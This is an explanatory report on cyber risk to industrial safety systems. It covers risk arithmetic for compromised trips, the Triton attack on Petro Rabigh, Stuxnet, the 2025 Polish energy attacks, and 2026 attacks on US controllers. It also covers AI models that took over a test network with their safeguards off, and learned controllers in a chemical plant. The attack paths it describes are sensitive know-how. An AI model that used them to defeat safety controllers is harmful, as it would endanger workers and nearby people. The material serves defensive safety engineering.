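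Most intrusions do not count towards f_c, because the intruder has to reach both systems, understand the process well enough to cause a dangerous condition, and want to do so. If intruders entered the plant's network once in ten years, and one intrusion in 100 met all three requirements, f_c would be 0.001 per year.

An intruder who reached only the control system would be much less dangerous. Opening the steam valve would then be one more initiating event, and both the trip and the relief valve would still work. Such attacks would have to happen once in ten years to add as much risk as a shared compromise that happened once in 1,000 years. The trip provides this 100-fold reduction in risk only while the intruder cannot change the trip.

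An intruder could also raise only the trip limit, and the vessel would then run normally until the next accidental control failure. If an intruder did this once in 100 years and nobody noticed for a year, the trip would be out of action 1% of the time. Its real PFD would be about 0.02 instead of 0.01, which would again double the burst frequency.

### Where no relief valve can help

The vessel is a favourable case because its last active layer is a spring-loaded relief valve. Such a valve relieves pressure, so it can't stop a storage tank from overflowing. HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses* recounts that, after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, investigators recommended a high-integrity system to prevent overfilling.

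Take a hypothetical tank whose level control fails once in ten years and whose only protection is an automatic trip on the inlet valve. To reach the vessel's figure of 1 in 100,000 a year, the trip needs a PFD of 0.0001, the best end of SIL 3. A shared compromise leaves no other layer, so its whole frequency goes into the total:

F = (0.1 × 0.0001) + f_c

If f_c is 0.001, the overflow frequency rises from 1 to 101 in 100,000 years. The vessel and the tank looked equally safe under ordinary LOPA, but the same rate of attack doubles the vessel's risk and multiplies the tank's by about a hundred. A shared compromise once in 100,000 years would be enough to double the tank's risk.

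A relief valve can also fail to protect against an event its designers did not consider. Engineers sized the vessel's valve for full heating. If an intruder could also force more liquid in and shut the outlet, the pressure might rise faster than the valve could release it, and even the remaining factor of 0.01 would be too optimistic. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) gives a comparable example at a reservoir. The attacker feeds the controller a false low water level, so it keeps the gates closed, and suppresses the alarm, so the operator does not intervene. The conventional safety study already includes both deviations, but as separate accidents, whereas the attacker causes them together and chooses when. The paper concludes that the plant needs a way to check the water level without using the main loop's equipment.

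### Methods that count attacks

Several researchers have tried to include attacks in layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a calculation that companies already use. *A Modified Layer of Protection Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems Security* identifies the mathematical assumptions of LOPA that attacks violate and argues that ignoring deliberate attacks leaves plants only partly protected. Tantawy and colleagues then developed Cyber LOPA, which accounts for failures caused by attacks as well as accidental failures and expresses the trade-off between reliability and security in a design. They tried it on a chemical reactor run by an industrial control testbed.

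The vessel's formula shows the trade-off in a simple form. If T is the highest burst frequency the company will accept, the trip has to satisfy

PFD of trip ≤ (T ÷ PFD of relief valve − f_c) ÷ f₀

Suppose T is 2 in 100,000 a year. With no attacks, a trip with a PFD of 0.02 would be enough. If f_c is 0.001, the trip needs a PFD of 0.01, and if f_c is 0.0019, it needs 0.001. As long as f_c is below 0.002, the company can choose between spending on reliability and on security. Once f_c reaches 0.002, the right-hand side is zero or less, so no trip is good enough, and the company has to make attacks rarer or add protection that the intruder cannot reach.

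Kosmowski's approach avoids estimating f_c. It uses the four security levels of IEC 62443, which run from protection against casual or accidental violations at level 1 to protection against skilled, motivated attackers with extended resources at level 4. The safety function then gets credit for no more than the security around it supports:

credited SIL = the lower of the verified SIL and the security level

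If the vessel's owner upgraded the trip from SIL 1 to SIL 2 but left the network at security level 1, the trip would still count as SIL 1. This agrees with the table, where a better trip made almost no difference under frequent attack. The rule is easy to apply, but it is a judgement, since no calculation shows that level 2 security corresponds to a PFD between 0.001 and 0.01.

A plant may also reach different security levels on different requirements, such as checking who is logged in or restricting the flow of data. Kosmowski combines them in a weighted average:

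security indicator = w₁ × SL₁ + w₂ × SL₂ + … , with weights that add up to 1

Averaging the levels is questionable. If a plant reaches level 3 on six requirements and level 1 on the seventh, with equal weights, the average is 2.7. Kosmowski's bands put anything from 2.5 up to 3.5 at level 3, so a SIL 3 trip would keep its full credit. But the other six requirements would not stop an attacker who could get in through the seventh. Experts could give that requirement more weight, but using the lowest level would be safer.

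*An Integrated Cyber-Risk–Based Process Safety Framework for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (2026) combines hazard analysis and LOPA with scores for known software vulnerabilities in chemical plants. The scores rate how severe a flaw is, which helps a company decide what to repair first, but they don't measure how often attackers will exploit it. *Safety Graph* (2026) models the response to a fault as well as the fault itself. In its example, a pressure sensor fails and the staff follow their safety procedure, which connects a workstation that had been off the network and so joins layers that were separate before the accident. The attacker moves through the workstation towards the remaining protection, and the reactor eventually ruptures. Earlier models, which covered only the cyber and physical layers, missed this path.

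### Whether an attack can have a frequency

One objection to the arithmetic with f_c is that an adversary has no failure rate. Engineers can estimate how often relief valves stick, but an attacker decides whether to act. The IET gives two reasons why such decisions are hard to treat statistically. First, an attack that now needs a state's resources may soon be within reach of novices, once someone finds a flaw and shares a tool. Second, records of past failures help to validate hardware failure rates but do not accurately predict future attacks.

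Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, raise the deeper objection that the attacker may react to the analysis. Suppose a defender ranks five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker learns the ranking. If the attacker avoids the top two because the defender is ready for them, and the bottom two because they would probably fail, the third becomes the most likely, and the ranking is now wrong because the attacker learned it. If the attacker instead picks whatever the defender thinks most likely to succeed, the ranking is right only because the attacker followed it, and a list in random order would have been just as accurate.

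Secrecy does not fully solve the problem, because attackers do research too. In another of their examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B 60%, and each would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can spend the whole budget on one attack and cut its deaths by 900,000, or split the budget and cut the deaths from either attack by 800,000. A defender using a conventional analysis would expect attack B and spend everything on it, which saves an expected 540,000 lives. If the attacker can find out whether B will work before choosing, and switches to A when it won't, splitting the budget saves more, an expected 576,000 lives, even though the defender's estimates of success were correct.

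Brown and Cox wrote about terrorists choosing between targets, and their argument applies most strongly to a determined attacker who has singled out one plant. It applies less to criminals who scan the internet for any exposed equipment, because their attacks on a large group of plants may occur at a fairly stable average rate for a few years. Even then, [the record of attacks with physical consequences] is short, and few of those attacks reached a safety system.

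One reply is to leave out the frequency, assume that the attack succeeds (a likelihood of one), and look only at the consequences. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *Leveraging ISA 62443-3-2 For IACS Risk Assessment and Risk Related Strategies* (2021) describes this as the first stage of the security standard's risk assessment. On the vessel, an intruder who reached only the control system would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a burst. With a shared compromise the chance would be 1 in 100, and on the overfilled tank it would be a certainty. These figures allow designs to be compared without guessing about attackers. They do not show how much a company should spend, because nearly every serious hazard looks intolerable if the attack is certain. The alliance accepts that this stage will seldom be enough. A more detailed assessment then has to estimate likelihood, and the alliance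 warns that ignoring the uncertainty in that estimate can lead to dangerous decisions.

Other analysts rank scenarios by consequence. ISA (2016) describes a procedure in which the analyst goes through the existing hazard study and checks whether an intruder could trigger the cause of each accident and defeat every safeguard. Control loops, safety functions and operators' responses to alarms generally count as hackable, while relief valves do not. If the cause and all the safeguards are hackable, the severity of the accident determines the security level the plant needs. According to the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, an ISA technical report includes a similar search, and IEC 61511 now requires a security risk assessment of the safety system. Purewal, in a presentation on HSE's guidance, keeps a rough substitute for likelihood by combining the consequence with the system's exposure and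 the difficulty of attacking it.

ISA's procedure would correctly flag the storage tank, but it would clear the vessel, because a scenario passes if it has one safeguard that an intruder cannot hack. Yet if f_c is 0.01, the vessel's risk is eleven times its target. The relief valve still works in 99 cases out of 100, but the company had counted on two layers and has only one left. The procedure is good at finding the worst cases, but a company that used it alone could miss plants where the surviving mechanical layer is too weak by itself.

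Brown and Cox propose using a range of probabilities when the defender cannot know the attacker's. The analyst can consider every probability that fits the evidence and choose the action whose worst result is least bad. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* applies a related idea to process risk with credal networks, probability models that use ranges where data are uncertain.

On the vessel, suppose the company knows only that f_c lies between 0.00001 and 0.01. It has money either for the tenfold better trip or for separate workstations and passwords that would make shared compromises ten times rarer. The better trip would give between 0.11 and 10.1 bursts per 100,000 years, compared with between 1.0 and 2.0 for separation. A company that wants to limit the worst case should choose separation, although the trip would be the better purchase if attacks proved very rare. The two options are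 equal when f_c is 0.001, so the company only has to judge whether a shared compromise is likely to happen more or less often than once in 1,000 years.

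## What attacks on physical processes have done

Past attacks provide some of the evidence on whether a shared compromise is likely to happen more or less often than once in 1,000 years. The best-documented case is the 2017 attack on Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. Intruders reached both the control system and the safety controllers, and the plant shut down twice before anyone realised why.

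### Triton at Petro Rabigh

The plant used Triconex safety controllers, made by the French company Schneider Electric, and researchers named the malware Triton after them, though some reports call it Trisis or HatMan. Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) gives a timeline based on public evidence, and Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* describes the steps that US prosecutors allege.

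By May 2017 the intruders were in the business network, which they had entered through a poorly configured firewall. The DMZ between the business and plant networks looked correctly laid out, but they got through it because it was misconfigured. They connected through the company's remote-access service outside working hours. Around 29 May they used the plant historian and an administrator's stolen password to reach an engineering workstation for the distributed control system (DCS). The same day they installed a backdoor on the workstation that programs the safety controllers.

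The one remaining physical barrier was a key switch on each Triconex controller. In the "run" position the controller normally refuses changes to its program, and in the "program" position it accepts them. The intruders found that staff had left some controllers in the program position. Those controllers raised alarms on the operators' screens, but according to Idaho National Laboratory, the operators dismissed the alarms because the plant's procedures only required them to acknowledge such alarms once a day.

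On 2 June the intruders loaded an early version of Triton onto a controller that protected burners and sulphur recovery equipment. Within minutes the controller detected a fault and shut the refinery down. E&E News, drawing on non-public documents and interviews with people close to the case, found that Schneider's specialists tested the controller on site and in a laboratory and saw nothing very unusual. The engineers blamed a mechanical fault, and the plant restarted after a week. Unexplained shutdowns usually come from failed parts, but because nobody thoroughly investigated the plant's security, the intruders had two more months in the network.

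At 7:43 pm on 4 August, during the Saudi weekend, the safety system tripped again. By then the intruders had put a newer version of Triton on six controllers. The engineers on shift saw nothing wrong on their screens or in the plant. This shutdown lasted ten days and cost an estimated $938,000 in revenue.

The August investigation went further. Engineers noticed unusual traffic between the business network and plant workstations, and the company called in a team from Saudi Aramco, its part-owner. The team found the malware. When the company began sending login codes by text message, the intruders tried to keep their access by changing the phone numbers in its contact lists to capture the codes. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) adds that they later broke into a file server to find out how the plant had responded.

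### Why the safety controllers tripped

A Triconex controller contains three processors that run the same program and vote on every output. If one processor's vote differs from the other two, the controller treats that processor as faulty and removes it from service, as Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) explains. In August, a validation check found that the application code on the redundant processors did not match, and the controllers went to their safe state. The FBI attributes the anomaly to software bugs in Triton.

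Suppose an intruder tries to raise the example vessel's trip limit from 14 bar to 20 bar. If the change reaches only one processor, the three copies hold limits of 20, 14 and 14, and the controller can detect the difference by comparing them. If it reaches all three, the copies agree on 20 bar and the vessel no longer trips at 14. Designers added the comparison to catch a random fault in one processor, but it can also catch an attack that fails to change all three.

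The fail-safe design helped Petro Rabigh, because the controllers responded to an internal fault by stopping the plant. But the company found the intruders only because Triton had bugs, and a version without them might have stayed in the controllers unnoticed.

### What the attackers intended

Midnight Blue, a security firm that analysed the malware in January 2018, describes four stages. The first three prepare the controller and install hidden access in its memory. The fourth would have carried the instructions for disrupting the plant, but investigators apparently did not recover it. The hidden access worked in any position of the key switch, so turning the key back to "run" would not have locked the intruders out.

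It is therefore well established that the intruders could change what the safety controllers did and had access to the control system. There is no public evidence that they used that access to push the process towards danger, and their purpose has to be inferred.

The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* gives the most serious interpretation of the Triton attack. Prosecutors allege that Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a Russian defence research institute, and others designed the malware to stop the refinery's safety systems from working while the plant appeared to run normally, so that they could damage the plant and injure people nearby. A grand jury returned the indictment in June 2021, and it remains an allegation. The FBI also attributes the malware to the institute, but does not describe the link as alleged.

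Midnight Blue also leans towards an intent to cause damage, because an attacker who only wanted to stop the plant had no need to compromise both systems or to try several times to deliver particular logic to the safety controllers. But E&E News's sources believed that the August trip was an accident and that the intruders meant to keep their access and wait. Some observers suggested that the plant was a convenient place for Russian hackers to practise. These accounts can be reconciled, since someone can prepare the means to cause an explosion without having decided to use it. For a safety engineer, the capability matters more than the intent, because the safety controllers are unreliable once an intruder can rewrite their logic.

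The plant also had other protection. Midnight Blue notes that, besides safety controllers, a plant may have sacrificial machine parts, enclosures, blast dampers, alarms and emergency procedures. Dragos argued that an attacker would have to find a point in the process where removing the trip leads to damage and no physical safeguard prevents it. It considered a plant shutdown easier to cause and more likely.

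How much those safeguards would have helped depends on the hazard. A relief valve does not protect against fuel gas collecting in an unlit furnace, because the pressure rises only when the gas ignites. Julian Gutmanis, who led Aramco's investigation according to E&E News's sources, named explosions and a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide as the worst cases. For hazards like these, part of the refinery may have been more like the storage tank that has only a trip than the vessel with a relief valve.

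### Where the accounts of Triton differ

Early reports disagree with later ones about whether Triton exploited a flaw in the controllers. Dragos wrote in December 2017 that it used no inherent vulnerability, and Midnight Blue wrote a month later that it used no previously unknown one. Schneider's investigators found a previously unknown flaw. The early reports missed it because Dragos did not have the two separate payload files and Midnight Blue lacked the one that installed the hidden access. Loading a program onto the controller required no flaw, because the controller did not check who was sending it and its key switch was in the program position. Taking control of the underlying firmware did require a flaw, and the file that both firms lacked contained that step. The flaw affected firmware versions 10.0 to 10.4 of one Triconex model, and Schneider released a corrected version in June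 2018.

The dates also conflict less than they first appear to. E&E News reports that Schneider's specialists arrived on a Saturday in June, while Idaho National Laboratory dates the shutdown to 2 June, a Friday, so the call-out probably came the next day. The laboratory also says that Dragos released its analysis in November. Dragos found the malware in mid-November and told its customers then, but published nothing until December, when the security company FireEye made its own report public.

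Sources differ on how many controllers were involved. Idaho National Laboratory describes six controllers that started a shutdown on 4 August, the FBI says "several" detected an anomaly, and E&E News reports that two emergency shutdown systems tripped and at least six controllers carried the malware. These figures may describe the same event, because one shutdown system can contain more than one controller. Dark Reading reports that the malware copied itself from one controller to others, but this is probably wrong, because Dragos and the laboratory both found that each run of the program attacked a single controller.

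### Stuxnet and false readings

Triton's attackers could have combined their hidden access with false information for the operators. Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, had already shown operators false readings while it damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The control-system specialist Ralph Langner (2013) describes two versions in *To Kill a Centrifuge*. The earlier one recorded 21 seconds of normal readings, then attacked the controllers that protected the centrifuges and closed valves to raise the pressure inside. It replayed the recording while the attack ran. The later version changed the speed of the rotors.

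Stuxnet misled the operators much as the frozen sensor on the example vessel would, but it falsified the readings at the moment it made the process dangerous. It therefore reached the control system, the operators' displays and a protective function. Midnight Blue calls Triton the first publicly known malware to target industrial safety controllers. This is still correct in a narrow sense, because the protection at Natanz ran on general-purpose Siemens controllers.

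### The attacks on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team, describes all the attacks as purely destructive.

At the farms, the attackers targeted the substations that connect them to the grid. They entered through internet-facing firewalls that required only a password, and many of the devices behind these still had factory-set passwords. They disabled the units that the grid operator uses to monitor and control each site. The farms kept generating electricity, but the operators lost contact with them. In two cases the attackers also disabled protection relays, the devices that detect and isolate electrical faults.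 At a few of the 30 sites, a single intrusion therefore disabled both remote control and part of the electrical protection. CERT Polska judged that the grid would have stayed stable even if all the farms had stopped generating.

The attack on the large heat plant did not reach any of the layers around the process. The intruders had been in the plant's business network for months, held administrator rights, and had searched for computers with "scada" in their names (SCADA is software for supervising industrial equipment). When they released malware to erase the company's computers, security software detected and blocked it.

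*Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (CERT Polska, 2026), published in August, first disclosed an attack on a second, smaller heat and power plant, which supplies 50,000 residents. The attackers stopped several of the plant's controllers and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and process water treatment. The operators reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, and customers kept their heat and electricity. The attack reached the control system, but nothing published suggests that it reached a separate safety system.

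CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces how the attackers reached the heat plant. They used a wind farm to enter a private mobile data network that the grid operator used to communicate with equipment at many sites. Any device on the network could contact any other, including a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password. According to CERT Polska, this was the first known attack through such a network, and the same configuration was common in Poland. The heat plant's engineers would have found only failed login attempts in their own firewall logs.

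The plant first blamed contractors, who were doing maintenance at the time, and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks that day. As at Petro Rabigh, the engineers accepted an ordinary explanation. Their quick repair also erased the logs stored on the controllers.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska blames the attack on a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attribute it, with moderate confidence, to a different group.

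### The 2026 attacks on US controllers

The most recent cases involve programmable logic controllers connected directly to the internet. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a US government warning first published by the FBI and six other agencies on 7 April, describes attacks on local government, water and energy organisations since at least March. The first version covered Rockwell Automation controllers, and an update on 22 July added equipment from Schneider Electric and Siemens.

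The attackers used the manufacturers' own programming software to copy the program from a controller, then changed or deleted parts of it. They also falsified the data on operators' displays. Some of the changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe condition without warning to the operators. At one site, the altered program kept the logic for the later steps but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. The FBI reports that some victims suffered operational disruption and financial loss.

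This resembles the shared compromise at Petro Rabigh, but it took far less work. One exposed controller contained the control program, the alarms and the shutdown logic, so the attackers did not have to cross a DMZ or take over a separate safety workstation. This is the danger of what The 61508 Association calls a common controller, in a form that no certifier would accept for a high-hazard plant. Small water utilities may never have had a separate safety system. Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities* discusses the July update together with a coordinated attack on water utilities in Minnesota.

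The agencies advise owners of Rockwell controllers to put the physical mode switch in the run position. Dragos gave the same advice about Triconex controllers in 2017.

| Attack | Control system | Operators' displays and alarms | Protection | Known physical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Altered | Falsified | Altered, in the earlier version | Damaged centrifuges |
| Petro Rabigh, 2017 | Reached, with no known change to the process | Correct, but staff dismissed the key-switch alarms | Six safety controllers compromised | Two shutdowns |
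| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Remote control disabled | Local displays wiped at some sites | Relays disabled in two cases | Generation continued |
| Smaller Polish heat plant, 2025 | Controllers stopped | Reached, with no known falsification | No known effect | Turbine and water treatment stopped |
| US controllers, 2026 | Programs altered | Falsified, with some alarms disabled | Shutdown logic disabled in the same controllers | Disruption and financial loss |

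### How often such attacks happen

Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells network protection for industrial sites, counted 57 publicly reported, deliberate attacks on industrial organisations that had physical consequences in 2025. An attack that halts a factory's production by encrypting its office computers can count the same as one that reprograms a plant's controllers. The figure is useful for estimating how often attacks interrupt production, but it greatly overstates how often anyone tampers with a controller and provides very little information about safety systems.

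Counts from public reports also miss cases. The attack on the smaller Polish heat plant clearly had physical consequences in 2025, but a list compiled before August 2026 could not have included it. If CERT Polska had not been investigating other attacks that day, the stopped turbine might still be recorded as a contractor's mistake. Petro Rabigh's June shutdown would probably still be recorded as a mechanical fault if the August one had not followed. A count could also be too high if it includes sites such as the Polish wind farms, where attackers destroyed equipment but generation continued. Whether those sites belong in the total depends on the definition.

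Petro Rabigh is the only well-documented case of a shared compromise in a plant with a separate safety system. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20,000 plants worldwide had programmable safety systems throughout the ten years from 2017 to 2026. One case in those 200,000 plant-years would be a rate of 1 in 200,000 a year. The rate that doubles the example vessel's risk, 1 in 1,000 a year, would have produced 200 cases. Undetected intrusions could explain part of that gap, but it is hard to believe they explain all of it.

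However, an average over all plants is a poor guide to the risk at a particular one. A refinery had a much higher risk than average if it was in a region with hostile neighbours, its safety workstation was on a shared network, and its keys were left in the program position. Simple sites with a single exposed controller also have a higher risk, as the 2026 attacks show. The average also describes a decade in which this kind of attack took a skilled team months.

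### What AI changes for attackers

Most of the work at Petro Rabigh was ordinary network intrusion: getting past a firewall, stealing passwords, and moving from one computer to the next. AI models can now do much of this by themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that the two OpenAI models took over its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The network had no deliberately planted way in, and both models did original security research to find one. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

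The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave them extra access at the start, and no defenders opposed them. The lack of defenders is more realistic for industry than it may seem. Intruders spent about three months in Petro Rabigh's networks before anyone looked for them, and in Poland they explored the smaller heat plant's network for a week, including on Christmas Day.

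Government warnings suggest that criminals already use AI for the simpler part of this work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). Neither warning establishes that AI has helped anyone defeat a safety system.

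Persistence could matter a good deal in attacks on plants. At the Polish wind farms, the attackers' automated tools worked through the devices in order and skipped the rest of a network section if one attempt failed. At the heat plant, the attackers failed to reach some motor drives because they tried the wrong port. An AI agent could notice such an error and try again. It could also test malware more thoroughly before use and catch bugs like those that exposed Triton.

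Causing damage also requires knowledge of the process. To burst the example vessel, an intruder would need to know which valve admits steam, what the trip limit is, how quickly the pressure rises, and that a relief valve opens at 16 bar. Dragos thought in 2017 that an attacker probably could not learn enough of this through network espionage alone, but Midnight Blue expected attackers to work it out from stolen documents, diagrams, historian data, controller settings and network traffic. It expected them to do this separately for each plant, because even plants that do the same job differ in scale and equipment.

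If Midnight Blue is right, AI can speed up this work, since much of it consists of reading technical documents and comparing them with data. The 2026 attacks on US controllers are some evidence for Midnight Blue's view. The attackers learned enough from a stolen program to disable its safety limits while keeping other functions running. The FBI does not attribute this to AI. But a water pump with one controller is much simpler than a refinery. Plant drawings can be out of date, and files may not record that a valve sticks or that an operator checks a local gauge on each round. Public evidence that models can work out how to damage a large plant is much weaker than the evidence that they can break into its network.

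An attacker who only wants to stop a plant needs far less of this knowledge, as the smaller Polish heat plant shows. Easier intrusion is therefore likely to cause more shutdowns before it causes more explosions. Shutdowns also carry some danger, because a plant passes through unusual conditions when it stops and restarts.

Faster discovery of software flaws would threaten safety controllers more directly, because plants are slow to replace them. Schneider corrected the flaw that Triton exploited in June 2018. In March 2022 the FBI warned that older versions of the controller were still in use and vulnerable to a similar attack.

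## How learned controllers are trained and run in working plants

Plant owners have also begun to put machine learning into the control system. In the best-documented case, a learned controller at ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, has controlled two valves on a distillation column for more than four years. Most published figures on such controllers come from the companies that sell or use them.

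### Learning from rewards

Many learned controllers come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries commands, receives a score for the results, and gradually learns to prefer the commands that score well. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) defines its parts. The state describes the plant at one moment, and an action is a command the controller can give. The reward is a number that scores an action in a given state, and the policy picks an action for each state. On the example vessel, the state could be the pressure and how fast it is changing, and the action could be the opening of the steam valve.

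Training searches for the policy π with the highest expected discounted reward:

V(π) = E[r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and E the average over random disturbances. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

An engineer has to write the reward. For the vessel, one possible reward for each minute is

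r = −(p − 10)² − 0.2·v

where p is the pressure in bar and v is the valve opening from 0 to 1. At 10.4 bar with the valve half open, the reward is −0.16 − 0.10 = −0.26. The factor 0.2 sets how much pressure error the company will accept to save steam.

The discount factor, γ, also changes what the controller does. Suppose a command saves steam worth 0.10 points now but lets the pressure drift, which brings a penalty of 0.12 points three minutes later. If γ is 0.9, the later penalty counts as 0.12 × 0.9³ = 0.087, so training favours the command. If γ is 0.99, it counts as 0.116, so training discourages the command.

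The program can't try every sequence of commands, so it estimates the long-run value of each action:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state)

Policy iteration estimates Q for the current policy, changes the policy to pick the action with the highest Q in each state, and repeats. For problems small enough to solve exactly, this process ends at an optimal policy. A distillation column has too many possible states to list, so programs represent Q or the policy with an adjustable function, often a neural network.

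The vessel's reward does not mark 14 bar as the trip limit. It deducts 16 points for a minute at that pressure, which is a heavy penalty, but a policy with a very good average score could still reach 14 bar on rare occasions. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) describes hard constraints, meaning limits a controller must never cross, as a major remaining challenge in process control.

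### Alternatives to a learned policy

A PID controller needs only its three constants, not a model of the plant. Yokogawa, a Japanese company that makes both distributed control systems (DCSs) and learned controllers, reports that PID performs poorly when several disturbances occur at once or when the target changes often (Yokogawa, 2022).

Model predictive control (MPC) is the main form of advanced process control (APC). At each cycle it uses a model to predict how the process will respond to different commands, and picks the sequence of commands that best meets the control objective within set limits. It then applies the first command and repeats the calculation with new measurements. On the vessel, an engineer could write "below 12 bar" into the calculation, but the real pressure could still exceed that limit if the model was wrong. According to Yokogawa, APC usually sends set points to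 PID loops and has trouble with rapid vaporisation, large changes in raw materials and changes to equipment.

A reinforcement-learning policy does most of this searching during training. In operation it only calculates one output from the current measurements, which is fast but leaves no explicit prediction for an engineer to inspect. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compares the guarantees of the different methods. MPC with a learned model can be proved stable and proved to stay within limits, provided that the assumptions about model error hold. Model-free reinforcement learning, which is given no equations for the plant, has no intrinsic guarantees, so engineers have to get them from something outside the policy.

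How a model learned does not determine who acts on its output. Yokogawa distinguishes AI that moves valves directly, AI that enters set points for conventional controllers, and AI that proposes set points to a person. Engineers call the last arrangement open-loop or advisory, because the model's output changes nothing in the plant until an operator acts. The same policy can run in advisory mode or without an operator carrying out its output, and at ENEOS Materials it ran both ways.

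### From plant data to a closed loop

*Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025), an article by employees of Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, describes a Yokogawa service that trains a learning program on a simulator. The company's software builds the simulator from two years of process history. Mistakes in the simulator do no harm, whereas each trial on a real column could spoil product or cause a trip.

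Engineers then review the trained policy. For the ENEOS Materials column, they ran it against past data to see whether it was stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. They repeated the test with live data and also checked whether the product would meet its specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the commands. If the policy's behaviour was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear, the team returned to training, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

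| Step | Where it runs | Network level |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Plant historian | Level 3 |
| Building the simulator and training | Vendor's office or cloud service | Outside the plant network |
| Engineering review | Engineers' computers, with past and then live data | Outside the plant, or Level 3 |
| Operator-approved advice | AI computer on site; the operator enters values on a DCS screen | Level 2.5 or 3, then Level 2 |
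| Closed loop | AI computer on site, which sends commands to the DCS | Level 2.5 or 3, then Levels 2 and 1 |
| Closed loop, small equipment | Edge controller beside the equipment | Level 1 |
| Update | Retraining off site, then installation on the AI computer | Outside the plant, then Level 2.5 or 3 |

Donepudi and colleagues place the on-site computer, which Yokogawa calls a Control AI Station, at Level 2.5 or 3. The other levels in the table are based on the equipment's functions in the Purdue model. The station exchanges data with the DCS through OPC, a set of standards that lets industrial software from different makers communicate. In closed-loop operation, a computer at roughly the historian's level can therefore move valves at the bottom of the network.

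For faster equipment, Yokogawa sells a version that runs on a small industrial controller, with cycles as short as 0.01 seconds. Yokogawa (2023) reports that in a test on an experimental furnace, the learned controller settled at its target in about 10 minutes, compared with about 30 for a PID controller with automatically chosen constants. Yokogawa's *AI Control Learning Service* provides the training tool in the cloud, and its standard simulator handles one input and one output. The customer can have the policy either control the equipment directly or choose set points for a PID loop.

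Donepudi and colleagues describe the algorithm as constantly learning. However, ENEOS Materials installs its model in numbered steps and keeps an older version available in case a new one fails. This suggests that the policy in service stays fixed between updates. A fixed policy makes review more useful because engineers can test the same policy that will run on the plant.

*LC-Opt* (2025), a test environment for the liquid cooling of data centres, proposes two more steps between simulation and control. First, engineers test the policy with real control hardware. Then, in shadow mode, the policy receives live measurements and calculates commands, but the system only logs them to compare them with the existing controller's. After these steps, the policy controls a non-critical part of the equipment under supervision before it controls anything more important. Shadow mode can reveal commands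 that look wrong, but it can't show how the plant would have responded to them.

### The ENEOS Materials column

The column at ENEOS Materials' Yokkaichi plant purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, by separating it from hydrocarbons that boil at similar temperatures. Operators had to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level and the product within specification while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. Rain or snow could disrupt this by suddenly changing the outside temperature. The plant had tried and failed to automate the task with its DCS and APC, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

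JSR, the chemical company that then owned the plant, began working with Yokogawa in August 2020. The companies trained a policy on a simulator and put it through review. For the next six months, the policy only recommended valve settings. Operators looked at each recommendation and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS.

The policy controlled both valves directly for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa user conference in 2026 that nobody had to take over and that the column made no off-specification product. Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's account of the talk.

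In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask if they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Yokogawa lists "explainable operation" among the algorithm's benefits, but the operators still found some of its moves unfamiliar after six months of reading its recommendations. The staff say they are now comfortable with it and have learned from some of the unusual moves. The policy keeps the level within 5% of its target, and they would like to keep it within about 2%.

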